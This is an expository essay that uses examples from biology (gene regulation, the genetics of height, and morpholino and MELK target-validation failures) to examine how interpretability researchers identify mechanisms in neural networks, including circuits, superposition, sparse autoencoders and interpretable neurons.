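The lac repressor formula worked in 17 new strains because the repressor's properties stayed the same when its surroundings changed. In *Predictive modeling reveals that higher-order cooperativity drives transcriptional repression*, Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2022) tried the same kind of theory on a fruit fly embryo.

The researchers took an enhancer of the gene hunchback, which the transcription factor Bicoid activates, and added one, two or three binding sites for the repressor Runt. They placed these sites near the promoter, far from it, or in the middle. The enhancer drove a reporter gene whose fresh RNA glowed, so they could film living embryos and measure the rate at which RNA polymerase started copying the gene. They planned to learn Runt's properties from the enhancers with one site and then predict how those with two or three would behave.

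The first difficulty was that, in embryos without Runt, the enhancer with a Runt site near the promoter drove the gene almost twice as fast as the enhancer with no sites. With no Runt present, the extra site should have made no difference. Kim and colleagues suspect that changing the DNA affected how the polymerase binds. They had to fit the unrepressed activity of each enhancer separately.

After that correction, the theory described all three one-site enhancers well. Runt bound equally strongly at every position but interfered less with the polymerase the farther away it was. According to the fitted energies, a Runt molecule at the near site cuts the polymerase's binding odds to about 10% of their normal value, compared with 26% at the middle site and 84% at the far site.

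If two Runt molecules act independently, these effects should multiply. The table compares the values predicted by that assumption with those Kim and colleagues obtained by fitting the two-site enhancers. Both columns give the odds of polymerase binding when both sites are occupied, as a percentage of the odds with no Runt.

| Occupied sites | If Runt molecules act independently | After fitting extra terms |
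|---|---|---|
| Middle and near | 2.5% | 20% |
| Far and near | 8% | 2.6% |
| Far and middle | 21% | 0.3% |

The independent model was roughly right for the far and near pair, but it predicted too much repression for the middle and near pair and too little for the far and middle pair. On the fitted values, Runt at both the middle and near sites represses less than Runt at the near site alone, while two weakly placed Runt molecules together repress very strongly. (The last value in the table is uncertain by about a factor of three.)

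Correcting the model's predictions required a term for a three-way interaction between two Runt molecules and the polymerase. A term for the two Runt molecules helping or hindering each other's binding was not enough by itself, but the far and middle pair required both terms.

Kim and colleagues then combined what they had learned from enhancers with one and two sites to predict how an enhancer with three would behave. The prediction was again wrong, this time overestimating the repression, so they had to add another term for all three Runt molecules acting on the polymerase together. They report two quite different values for this term, about 7 kT and about 2 kT, though either would weaken the repression.

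The theory could describe every enhancer once its extra terms were fitted, but it could not reliably predict a more complex enhancer from simpler ones. The control region of the sea urchin gene endo16 has more than 30 binding sites. If every pair and every group of three among 30 sites needed its own term, researchers would have to measure 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

Kim and colleagues don't know, however, whether a fourth site would need yet another term, and they suggest that a model that doesn't assume equilibrium might need only interactions between pairs. The extra terms could also stand for molecules that the model leaves out, such as co-repressors, which help repressors act. If so, adding those molecules to the model might make Runt's behaviour look consistent again.

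### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a complete list of parts, with an arrow for every interaction, may not determine what a circuit does. In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2015) studied this with a Boolean model like the one of the sea urchin embryo, but with only three genes. Each gene has a rule that sets its next state for each of the circuit's eight possible states. The three rules together involve 24 yes-or-no choices, so there are 16,777,216 possible circuits, and Payne and Wagner ran all of them.

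Suppose genes A and B each keep themselves in whatever state they start in, and both regulate a third gene, C. All three rules below have this same wiring diagram.

| A | B | C under "A and B" | C under "A or B" | C under "A and not B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | off |
| on | off | off | on | on |
| off | on | off | on | off |
| on | on | on | on | off |

If A starts on and B starts off, the first circuit leaves C off and the second turns it on. A biologist who knew only which genes regulate which could not predict whether C would turn on.

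The 16.8 million circuits have only 104 different wirings. Payne and Wagner define a function as a starting state paired with the steady state that the circuit reaches from it, or a combination of such pairs. By that definition, every wiring can have at least 12 functions, and the median wiring has 994. Part of this variety arises because the arrows in their diagrams do not distinguish activation from repression. Marking that difference would separate "A and not B" from the other two rules in the table, but "A and B" and "A or B" would still look identical.

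Different wirings can also produce the same function. At least 60% of the 104 wirings can produce any given function, and the average is 89%, so researchers can infer little about the wiring from one behaviour. On average, only 42% can produce a given pair of functions. These percentages count what is possible in a very simple model, and evolution may favour some circuits over others, but they suggest that researchers can rule out more candidate circuits by testing several behaviours than by testing one.

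Davidson's model of the sea urchin embryo avoided the problem because it included the rule for each gene as well as the connections between genes. Interpretability researchers have the weights, so they can also study more than the connections. But automated methods for finding circuits often return only a list of connections, and someone still has to work out what information passes along them.

### The BERT neuron with three meanings

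An early warning about settings in neural networks came from work on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what each neuron represents by looking at the ten sentences that activated it most strongly.

Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, it responded most to sentences that described historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, it responded most to those about people pulling out objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each collection alone would have supported a clear and different interpretation. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections.

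The neuron's function did not change between collections. BERT gives similar sentences similar internal activity, and each collection covers its own region of the possible activity patterns. So the sentences that lie farthest in any direction within one region are often similar to one another, whether or not the direction means anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this with random directions. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the lists for random directions and 80% of those for neurons, but in only 14% of lists of random sentences.

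*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons closely tied to predicting one particular next token are less prone to this illusion. It tested them on The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of text, and the examples that activated each neuron most strongly came from at least two kinds. This is a sensible precaution, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron might still reach its highest activity in only one kind of text. Looking only at the strongest examples also misses what a neuron does at lower activity.

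### Multiple choice without A, B, C and D

In BERT, researchers had mistaken a property of their data for a property of the neuron. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) later found that some attention heads in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, did behave differently depending on the format of the question. The paper examined how the model, after identifying the right answer to a multiple-choice question, finds the letter next to that answer and outputs it.

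Lieberum and colleagues found "correct letter" heads that attend from the end of the prompt to the right label and copy it. These heads choose the label by comparing a signal at the end of the prompt with signals at A, B, C and D. The researchers could compress these signals to three dimensions without hurting the heads' performance on ordinary questions. They guessed that the signals represented something like "third item in the list".

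If that was right, the heads should work with other labels too. Lieberum and colleagues tested this by changing the prompts:

- Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
- Replacing A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P made the compressed heads much less effective. They recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
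- With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Chinchilla itself did badly on these questions, so this result is harder to interpret.

The signal for the second item pointed in a similar direction whatever its label, but it was weaker for random letters than for B, and weaker still for numbers. It seems to have partly represented "second item" and partly "B". The explanation still held when the punctuation changed but not when the labels did, though a researcher might have expected both changes to matter equally little. Lieberum and colleagues thought that such details would also matter for unusual prompts, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

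### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In Chinchilla, the same heads worked less well on new inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found apparently different circuits for different inputs when they studied how the Pythia language models copy sequences. Each prompt in the task, which Niu and colleagues introduced in 2025, contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model has to produce the target. This requires only matching a pattern, so the choice of words should not matter.

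They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's training data. Each band had 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. A fifth set drew on all four bands, using common words more often. Five models and three fresh samples of prompts from each of the five sets gave the 75 circuits.

They found each circuit by pruning connections one at a time. To remove a connection, they replaced its signal with the signal from a version of the prompt that had random words in place of the repeated ones. The circuits contained about 31% of the connections in the smallest model and about 3% in the largest.

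In the four larger models, circuits for rare words had more connections than circuits for common words. They also transferred better. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands of words got 92% of prompts with more common words right, while circuits from the two more common bands got only 72% of prompts with rarer words right. These results alone might suggest that the model has special machinery for rare words.

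But much of the variation also appeared when they repeated the search with words from the same band. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared an average of 37% of their combined connections, while two from the same band shared 39%. The difference is statistically reliable but tiny.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether connections found in only one band's circuit helped specifically on that band. They started with the connections common to all five circuits and added those unique to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the connections came from and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of randomly chosen connections raised it by one point. But in the small transformers they had trained to switch between two rules, the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

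The shared connections also included a copying mechanism that researchers already knew from other models. It uses two kinds of attention head:

1. A previous-token head records at each position which word came just before. If C is followed by D, the position of D now carries the information "after C".
2. When C appears again at the end of the prompt, an induction head looks for a position marked "after C", finds D and copies it.

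In the largest model, the circuits for every set of words shared all 25 heads with the attention pattern of an induction head. This is good evidence for a single mechanism because it identifies the steps as well as showing that the circuits get similar scores.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They took the model's activity at the final position while it processed words from one band and inserted it into a run on words from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the transplanted activity at least 94% of the time, almost regardless of band. But they report this result for the layer where the transplant worked best, which was the last layer in three of the five models. By then the activity may contain little more than the finished answer, so two quite different mechanisms could both pass the test.

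They repeated the main comparisons on a grammar task, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are" to match the subject of a sentence. Connections unique to one band again helped the other bands almost as much, but circuits for rare words were not consistently larger. The difference in size therefore seems specific to the copying task.

Word frequency does affect how early the models settle on their answer. They do so 61% to 72% of the way through their layers with common words, but 78% to 90% of the way through with rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues do not know why. They also did not examine features inside the heads and MLPs, where the computation might differ even if the same heads and MLPs are involved. They cite Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that heads in the circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John can carry different signals for different sentence templates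 while still playing the same role.

### Telling one mechanism from two

Two circuits may therefore carry out the same mechanism despite having different connections, or different mechanisms despite having the same parts. Researchers can first repeat the circuit search on the same kind of input. If the resulting circuits differ from each other as much as they differ from circuits for other inputs, the inputs are probably not the cause. If circuits for different inputs differ more than the repeats do, researchers can swap them and test whether each works on the other's inputs. Two different mechanisms can pass this test if they give the same answers, so researchers also need to compare the intermediate steps, well before the final layer.

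Whether a part seems to act the same way in different settings depends on how much detail the description includes. For copying, "find the earlier match and copy what followed" holds for both common and rare words, but the list of connections changes each time someone extracts it, so the list is too detailed to serve as a general account of how the model copies. In Chinchilla, by contrast, the simple description "third item in the list" failed because it left out the signal's dependence on the letters. To learn which details they can leave out, researchers have to change the inputs and check whether the simpler description still predicts the outcome.

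Details that don't affect a prediction about behaviour may still matter for an intervention. Researchers can predict which word Pythia will copy without knowing which of several interchangeable connections carries the signal. But they can't ignore this detail if they want to stop the copying by cutting a few connections, because the signal may get through by another route. Similarly, a drug that blocks a protein may kill one strain of yeast but not another, even if the protein does the same job in both.

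## What if no small set of parts is responsible?

The copying circuits in Pythia varied a good deal, but they shared a short mechanism built from two kinds of attention head. Many biological traits, unlike a disease such as sickle-cell anaemia, don't come from a small set of parts. Height is the best-studied example.

Sickle-cell anaemia comes from a change to a single DNA base in the gene for part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The change swaps one amino acid for another. In someone who inherits the altered gene from both parents, haemoglobin molecules stick together in stiff fibres when oxygen runs low. The red blood cells then bend into a sickle shape and block small blood vessels. Other genes affect how severe the disease is, but a doctor can diagnose it from that one base.

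Height runs in families too. Twin studies put its heritability at about 80%, meaning that genetic differences account for about 80% of the variation in height among the people studied. But height is polygenic, meaning that very many genetic variants affect it, each by a small amount, rather than one gene with a tall version and a short version.

Early geneticists doubted that genes could explain such traits. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts that one camp studied traits that come in a few distinct forms, while the other objected that most traits vary smoothly. Ronald Fisher reconciled them in 1918 by showing that many genes together can produce smooth variation. If a gene has two versions, a person can carry zero, one or two copies of the version that adds height, which gives three possible results. A hundred such genes with equal effects give 201 possible totals,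 and most people end up near the middle. But for most of the 20th century, nobody knew how many genes were involved or how much each one mattered.

### Searching the whole genome

In a genome-wide association study, geneticists look for small effects without guessing in advance which genes matter. To study height, they measure many people and use a chip to read each person's DNA at hundreds of thousands of SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms), places where people commonly differ by one base. For each SNP, they compare the average height of people with zero, one and two copies of one of its versions. If the averages are 170.0, 170.1 and 170.2 cm, each copy is associated with an extra millimetre of height.

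If geneticists tested a million SNPs with no effect and accepted any result with a one-in-20 probability of arising by chance, they would make about 50,000 false discoveries. They therefore use a threshold of about one in 20 million, and need hundreds of thousands of people to detect an effect of one millimetre.

Even a real association may not identify the cause. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a SNP can correlate with height just because it lies near a variant that affects height. *Towards identification of molecular mechanisms of short stature* calls it a "rare exception" when researchers show that the SNP itself is responsible.

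The first three of these studies of height covered more than 50,000 samples in total and found 54 places in the genome linked to height. According to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, those places explained only about 5% of the variation in height, and most had no previously known link to it. *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face* reports that a 2010 study of over 180,000 people raised the count to 180 places and the share to about 10%. With more than 700,000 people, geneticists reached about 3,290 variants (SNPs) and perhaps 24%, according to *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine*. The number of variants had grown about 60-fold since the first three studies, while the share of variation explained had grown about fivefold.

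The largest study so far, *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022), drew on 5.4 million people and found 12,111 SNPs independently associated with height. *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* reports that, among Europeans, these account for nearly all of the heritability that common SNPs can explain. They fall into 7,209 separate stretches of the genome, according to *Development and validation of a polygenic risk score for height*. Most 100,000-base windows of the genome seem to contribute to height.

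Before researchers could search whole genomes, they usually tested candidate genes, chosen for their known functions. For depression they favoured genes involved in serotonin signalling, and many small studies reported links. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the best-known candidates in very large samples and found that, as a group, they were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Biologists were right that the serotonin transporter carries serotonin, but knowing what a gene does had not told them whether differences in it explain why some people become depressed.

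### Core genes and all the others

In 2017 Evan Boyle, Yang Li and Jonathan Pritchard proposed the omnigenic model to explain why so many genes affect one trait. In this model, a limited number of core genes affect the trait directly. Because genes regulate one another, a change to almost any other gene active in the relevant tissue slightly alters what the core genes do. As *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions* summarizes the argument, these peripheral genes outnumber the core genes by 100 to one or more, so their small effects can add up to more than the core genes' large ones.

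Suppose a tissue uses 10,000 genes, of which 100 are core genes for a trait. Even if each core gene accounts for 25 times as much of the trait's variation as each peripheral gene, the 9,900 peripheral genes together account for about 80% of the variation.

*GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, a follow-up by proponents of the omnigenic model, reports that even the level of urate in the blood is hugely polygenic. It argues that a simpler explanation of polygenic disease therefore can't be complete. On that explanation, a disease like diabetes combines several processes, such as fat storage and insulin release, and inherits the genetics of all of them. The study could still pick out core genes and pathways for such molecular traits. A geneticist can therefore learn biology from the strongest associations, even though they explain only a small part of why people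 differ.

A quantitative geneticist interviewed in *Challenges in understanding common disease* did "not quite understand the fuss", since geneticists had known for years that common diseases are highly polygenic. According to *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction*, other critics think the omnigenic model oversimplifies complex traits and concentrates too much on finding core genes.

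The interviewed geneticist's more important point was that although blood lipids and heart disease are both polygenic, statins lower lipids and prevent heart disease mainly by blocking one enzyme. Association studies measure how much ordinary genetic differences between people matter, but a drug or a rare mutation can change a protein's activity far more than common variants do. One altered base in the gene FGFR3, for example, causes achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, even though common variants in any one gene have little effect on height. Likewise, ablating part of a network can have a large effect even if ordinary variation in that part explains little about why the network answers one prompt differently from another.

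### Predicting height without explaining it

Geneticists can use the associations for prediction even if they don't know what most of the variants do. They calculate a polygenic score:

score = Σ<sub>j</sub> β<sub>j</sub> x<sub>j</sub>

Here x<sub>j</sub> is the number of copies of variant j that a person has (0, 1 or 2), and β<sub>j</sub> is the variant's estimated effect per copy. Someone with two copies of a variant whose effect is 2 mm and one copy of a variant whose effect is −1 mm scores 3 mm. A real score for height adds up thousands of such terms.

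*A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization* describes these scores as a way to use the whole signal when single effects are too small to interpret. According to the review, it is unclear what it means to call one variant a cause of height when most of the genome contributes, and current laboratory tests probably cannot detect such subtle effects. A score can predict who will be tall but not what editing one of the variants would do, because many of them only mark a nearby variant that has the effect.

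That is also one reason the scores work less well in other populations. Suppose a marker accompanies the variant that matters 95% of the time in one population and 60% of the time in another. A score that uses the marker's effect from the first population will often be wrong in the second. Yengo and colleagues' map is also much less complete for people of non-European ancestry, so it misses variants that matter more in other populations. If geneticists knew the mechanism, they could work out which effects should carry over, but with only a score they have to measure them again.

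The closest counterpart in a network is a linear probe, a weighted sum of many activities that researchers train to detect, for example, whether a text is about medicine. A probe can be accurate without showing whether or how the network uses the information.

### Five concepts in two neurons

Geneticists can't explain height, but they can identify genes as parts, because the cell starts and stops copying DNA at particular places even when genes overlap or are spliced. Neural networks may have no such natural parts. Neurons are the obvious candidates, but some respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars, which seemed to rule neurons out. The usual explanation for such neurons was superposition.

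*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates superposition with five concepts that share two neurons. One way is to space the concepts 72° apart around a circle. "Dog" is then the pair of activities (1, 0), "apple" is (0.31, 0.95) and "heart" is (−0.81, 0.59), with "boat" and "eye" in the remaining positions. To read how strongly a concept is present, the network multiplies each neuron's current activity by the matching number in the concept's pair and adds the two products.

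| Concepts present | Dog | Apple | Heart | Boat | Eye |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Dog and heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If only "dog" is present, it has the highest reading, and the network can ignore anything below 0.5. But "dog" and "heart" together add up to (0.19, 0.59), which points in the direction of "apple". The network therefore wrongly detects "apple" and misses both "dog" and "heart". The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together. Most concepts are absent from most texts, so a network might gain more from the extra storage than it loses from occasional errors. Anthropic researchers found this kind of overlap in a tiny network that had to keep track of 400 features with 30 neurons.

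A neuron can also respond to several concepts without any crowding. Suppose two neurons represent two concepts as (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives this as one of three ways in which neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition, though many researchers have treated the two as the same.

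### What sparse autoencoders promised

If superposition was the problem, researchers needed a way to recover the overlapping features. A sparse autoencoder tries to write a network's activity x as

x ≈ b + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub> d<sub>i</sub>

where d<sub>i</sub> is the direction of feature i, f<sub>i</sub> is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. The sum usually includes many more features than the network has neurons at that point. In the basic version, training minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus λ Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>, a penalty that keeps most features at zero. The hope was that each d<sub>i</sub> would turn out to be one of the network's real parts, with a single meaning.

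The approximation has never been very close. In a comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much worse a language model predicts text when an SAE's version of its activity at one layer replaces the original. The model usually did only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires SAEs at several layers, which may add further errors. Neel Nanda replied that the problem seemed real but that losses are hard to convert into computing power. The transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues built later also imitated its model only roughly.

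Bushnaq also explained why many papers made the error look small. They reported the loss on a linear scale, where a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. The first is much worse, because a model needs far more training to improve from 2.0 to 1.5 than from 5.0 to 4.5. An SAE could therefore miss half of a model's features, or even 90%, while raising the loss by only a fraction of a point.

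Researchers also choose how many features an SAE has and how large λ is, so they partly decide how many parts they find. And a direction may not have a fixed meaning. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that makes a language model do four different tasks, depending on the vector's strength. Two other vectors each produced one task, but their sum produced a third, unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the directions that models normally use may have more predictable effects. But the experiment is a good reason not to assume that doubling a direction's strength doubles the amount of a concept.

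### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had worked on *Zoom In*, the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, but now thinks that *Zoom In* misread its examples. In one, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later use. According to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination.

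The essay's best evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, the image network in *Zoom In*. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata kept the network's size and training data the same, added later improvements to the architecture, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions responded to broad categories, such as cars in general, while those in larger versions responded to particular kinds of car. If networks use superposition when they run short of neurons, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things instead.

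The evidence for language models is less complete. In recent models, a neuron's activity can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and Cammarata counts each sign separately, as a "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, roughly 90% of poles had one main job and about 7% had two related ones. Cammarata did not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and newer models, but the two figures use different criteria.

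The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. During training, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata sees this as one job that has branched, but a stricter judge might count two. The figure also depends on whether weak activity counts, since a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says the exact percentage matters less than whether a neuron's jobs are related, and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

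Goodfire followed it in November with a more technical study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts at each layer and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. Bushnaq's warning that a small percentage rise in loss can represent a lot of training applies here too.

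Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these connections into "modes", so that a neuron with two different uses would have two modes even if its inputs looked alike. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, but this test is fairly easy because random text rarely has anything to do with the neuron. In a harder test, they ablated a neuron and replaced its activity, token by token, with the activity predicted from its description. When the neuron was highly active, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

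testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts these results came from and whether they would hold for gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown that a neuron can seem to have a different meaning in each collection of text. The unusual inputs matter most for safety, since they are where researchers most need to anticipate what a model will do.

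In contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, combinations of neurons called principal components give more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons do. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, but the result at least shows that readable neurons are not guaranteed.

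In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need for compression, but thinks that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A model with GPT-3's 96 layers and four neurons per stream dimension in each layer would have 384 neurons for every dimension of the stream, so they couldn't all write to separate directions. If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's readable neurons are compatible with a crowded stream, and SAEs may still be useful for reading the stream even if researchers don't need them for the neurons.

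### Readable parts, but how many?

Researchers may be able to read each part and still be unable to explain a behaviour with only a few parts. Geneticists can read every gene, but height still depends on many of them. A pseudonymous group, inneratom-ai (2026), tested whether a few parts are enough in 23 open models. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the group allowed each model a 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many of its most active neurons it had to keep for each token. The table shows the models without mixture-of-experts layers.

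| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about 20-fold. The group also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% left out one expert that is always active. When the group counted that expert and ranked all the neurons together, the same model needed 12%, which is still a small share.

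These counts are not quite comparable to the 12,111 variants for height. A model predicting a token draws on grammar, the topic, the names mentioned so far and much else, so the 286,000 neurons are more like the genes a cell needs to stay healthy than the genes that shape one trait. A single behaviour may depend on far fewer neurons.

Recalling a fact is closer to a single trait. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same neuron is active for a question about a password-cracking program and a question about the author of a Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs doesn't mention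 John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure isn't comparable to Cammarata's percentages, which count all the jobs a neuron has. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. They read these outputs with the J-lens, a tool that *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls useful but limited, so some of their labels may be wrong.

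They then changed neurons to make the model get facts wrong. This usually took many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact. A network that stores facts this way doesn't need a neuron for each one, because a small number of readable neurons can distinguish a great many facts by their combinations. A hundred neurons, for example, form 161,700 groups of three.

Facts in a language model therefore look polygenic, like height, but easier to interpret. Most of the first places in the genome that geneticists linked to height had no obvious connection with it, whereas people can often see from the labels of the neurons behind a fact why those neurons are involved. It would be stronger evidence if someone could pick out the neurons from their labels before learning which ones matter. Researchers tried to pick out genes for depression in a similar way, and failed.

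Readable neurons also don't make a fact easy to remove. Changing one neuron will usually leave the fact in place, and changing many will affect whatever else those neurons contribute to. For example, suppressing the "John" neuron to remove the name of the Gospel's author would also interfere with what the model has learned about cracking passwords.

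## How do researchers come to believe in false mechanisms?

Researchers who don't know about an intervention's side effects can mistake them for the effect they were looking for. Biologists made this mistake many times with a tool for switching genes off.

### Defects that mutants do not have

In the early 2000s, zebrafish researchers had no efficient way to mutate a chosen gene. Like the biologists who mapped the sea urchin network, they used morpholinos, which block a gene's product but leave the gene intact. Injected embryos often developed striking defects, which researchers took as evidence of what the gene does.

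Gene editing later let researchers check morpholino results. *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes* (Kok, Shin and colleagues, 2015) describes mutations in more than 20 zebrafish genes. Only a few of the mutations harmed the embryos, and mutants for ten of the genes lacked the defects published for the matching morpholinos. The team also compared other published defects with a large collection of mutants from the Sanger Zebrafish Mutation Project, and about 80% of the morpholino defects did not appear in the mutants.

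Most of the defects could have been side effects, for example from morpholinos sticking to the wrong RNA. But mutants can mislead too, if they compensate for the lost gene. For example, a morpholino against egfl7 causes severe blood vessel defects, while egfl7 mutants look normal because they compensate. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to tell which result to believe.

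Researchers mated fish that each carried one mutant copy of egfl7 and injected the offspring with the morpholino. A side effect wouldn't depend on egfl7, so it should harm mutants as much as normal embryos. Since a quarter of the offspring should be mutants, a side effect would predict about eight mutants among the 32 damaged embryos examined. There were only three. At half the dose, mutants made up one of the 42 damaged embryos and eight of the ten that looked healthy. The mutants also made more of a related protein, and injecting RNA for that protein repaired some of the embryos that had received the morpholino. For egfl7, the morpholino therefore gave a more accurate result than the mutation did.

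*Hmx3a Has Essential Functions in Zebrafish Spinal Cord, Ear and Lateral Line* applies the same test to another gene, hmx2, but rules out compensation as the reason its mutants have normal spinal cords. In *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, Law and Sargent (2014) withdrew the conclusion of their own earlier morpholino work because their pak4 mutants turned out normal and fertile. They warn that a morpholino can mislead even when a rescue with RNA seems to confirm the result, so a rescue is good evidence but not proof.

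Nobody knows how much of the 80% comes from side effects and how much from compensation. *Gene Editing Versus Morphants* (Morcos, Vincent and Moulton, 2015), a reply to Kok and colleagues, points out that one of the Kok team's experiments used 20 nanograms of morpholino per embryo, four times the dose in the study it was checking. It adds that most of the published experiments in the comparison had not reported the usual controls. The reply has a conflict of interest, since its affiliations include Gene Tools, a company that sells morpholinos, but the criticism is fair. The 80% describes the published literature, and a careful experiment with a low dose may do much better.

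Temporary and permanent interventions can also have different effects in brains. Hu and colleagues cite work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region stopped the birds singing, while birds with permanent damage there soon recovered. The sudden silencing had also disrupted circuits further along, which made the region seem more important than it was. Ablating part of a neural network is a similarly sudden change, since the rest of the network has no chance to relearn.

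### A cancer target that cancer cells do not need

MELK is a protein that many tumours make in large amounts. To find out whether tumours need it, researchers used RNA interference, which destroys a gene's messenger RNA and, like a morpholino, can affect genes other than its target. The cancer cells stopped multiplying. *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer* counts 33 articles that linked MELK to cancer. Companies developed drugs to block MELK, and one, OTS167, entered four clinical trials.

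In *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable the MELK gene itself. They targeted seven sites in the gene, in two breast cancer cell lines and one melanoma line. The melanoma cells doubled every 16.8 hours without MELK and every 16.9 hours with it.

The cells might have adapted to losing MELK while the researchers were growing enough of them to test. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues mixed edited and unedited cells and tracked the share of edited ones from the start. They did this in 13 cancer cell lines, seven of them from triple-negative breast cancer, the type that supposedly needed MELK most. In those seven lines, disabling genes known to be essential cut the share of edited cells by a factor of 5 to 100. Editing a stretch of DNA that cells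 can do without usually cut it by a factor of 1.2 to 2, and disabling MELK typically reduced it no more than that. Without the comparison to essential genes, poor editing could have explained why disabling MELK had no effect.

OTS167 was thought to stop cancer cells growing by blocking MELK, but it worked equally well on cells without MELK, so it must have been acting on something else. In one cell line, the concentration that halved growth averaged 10 nanomolar with MELK and 11 without. In 2019, members of the same team reported that several other experimental cancer drugs also kept killing cells that lacked the drugs' supposed targets.

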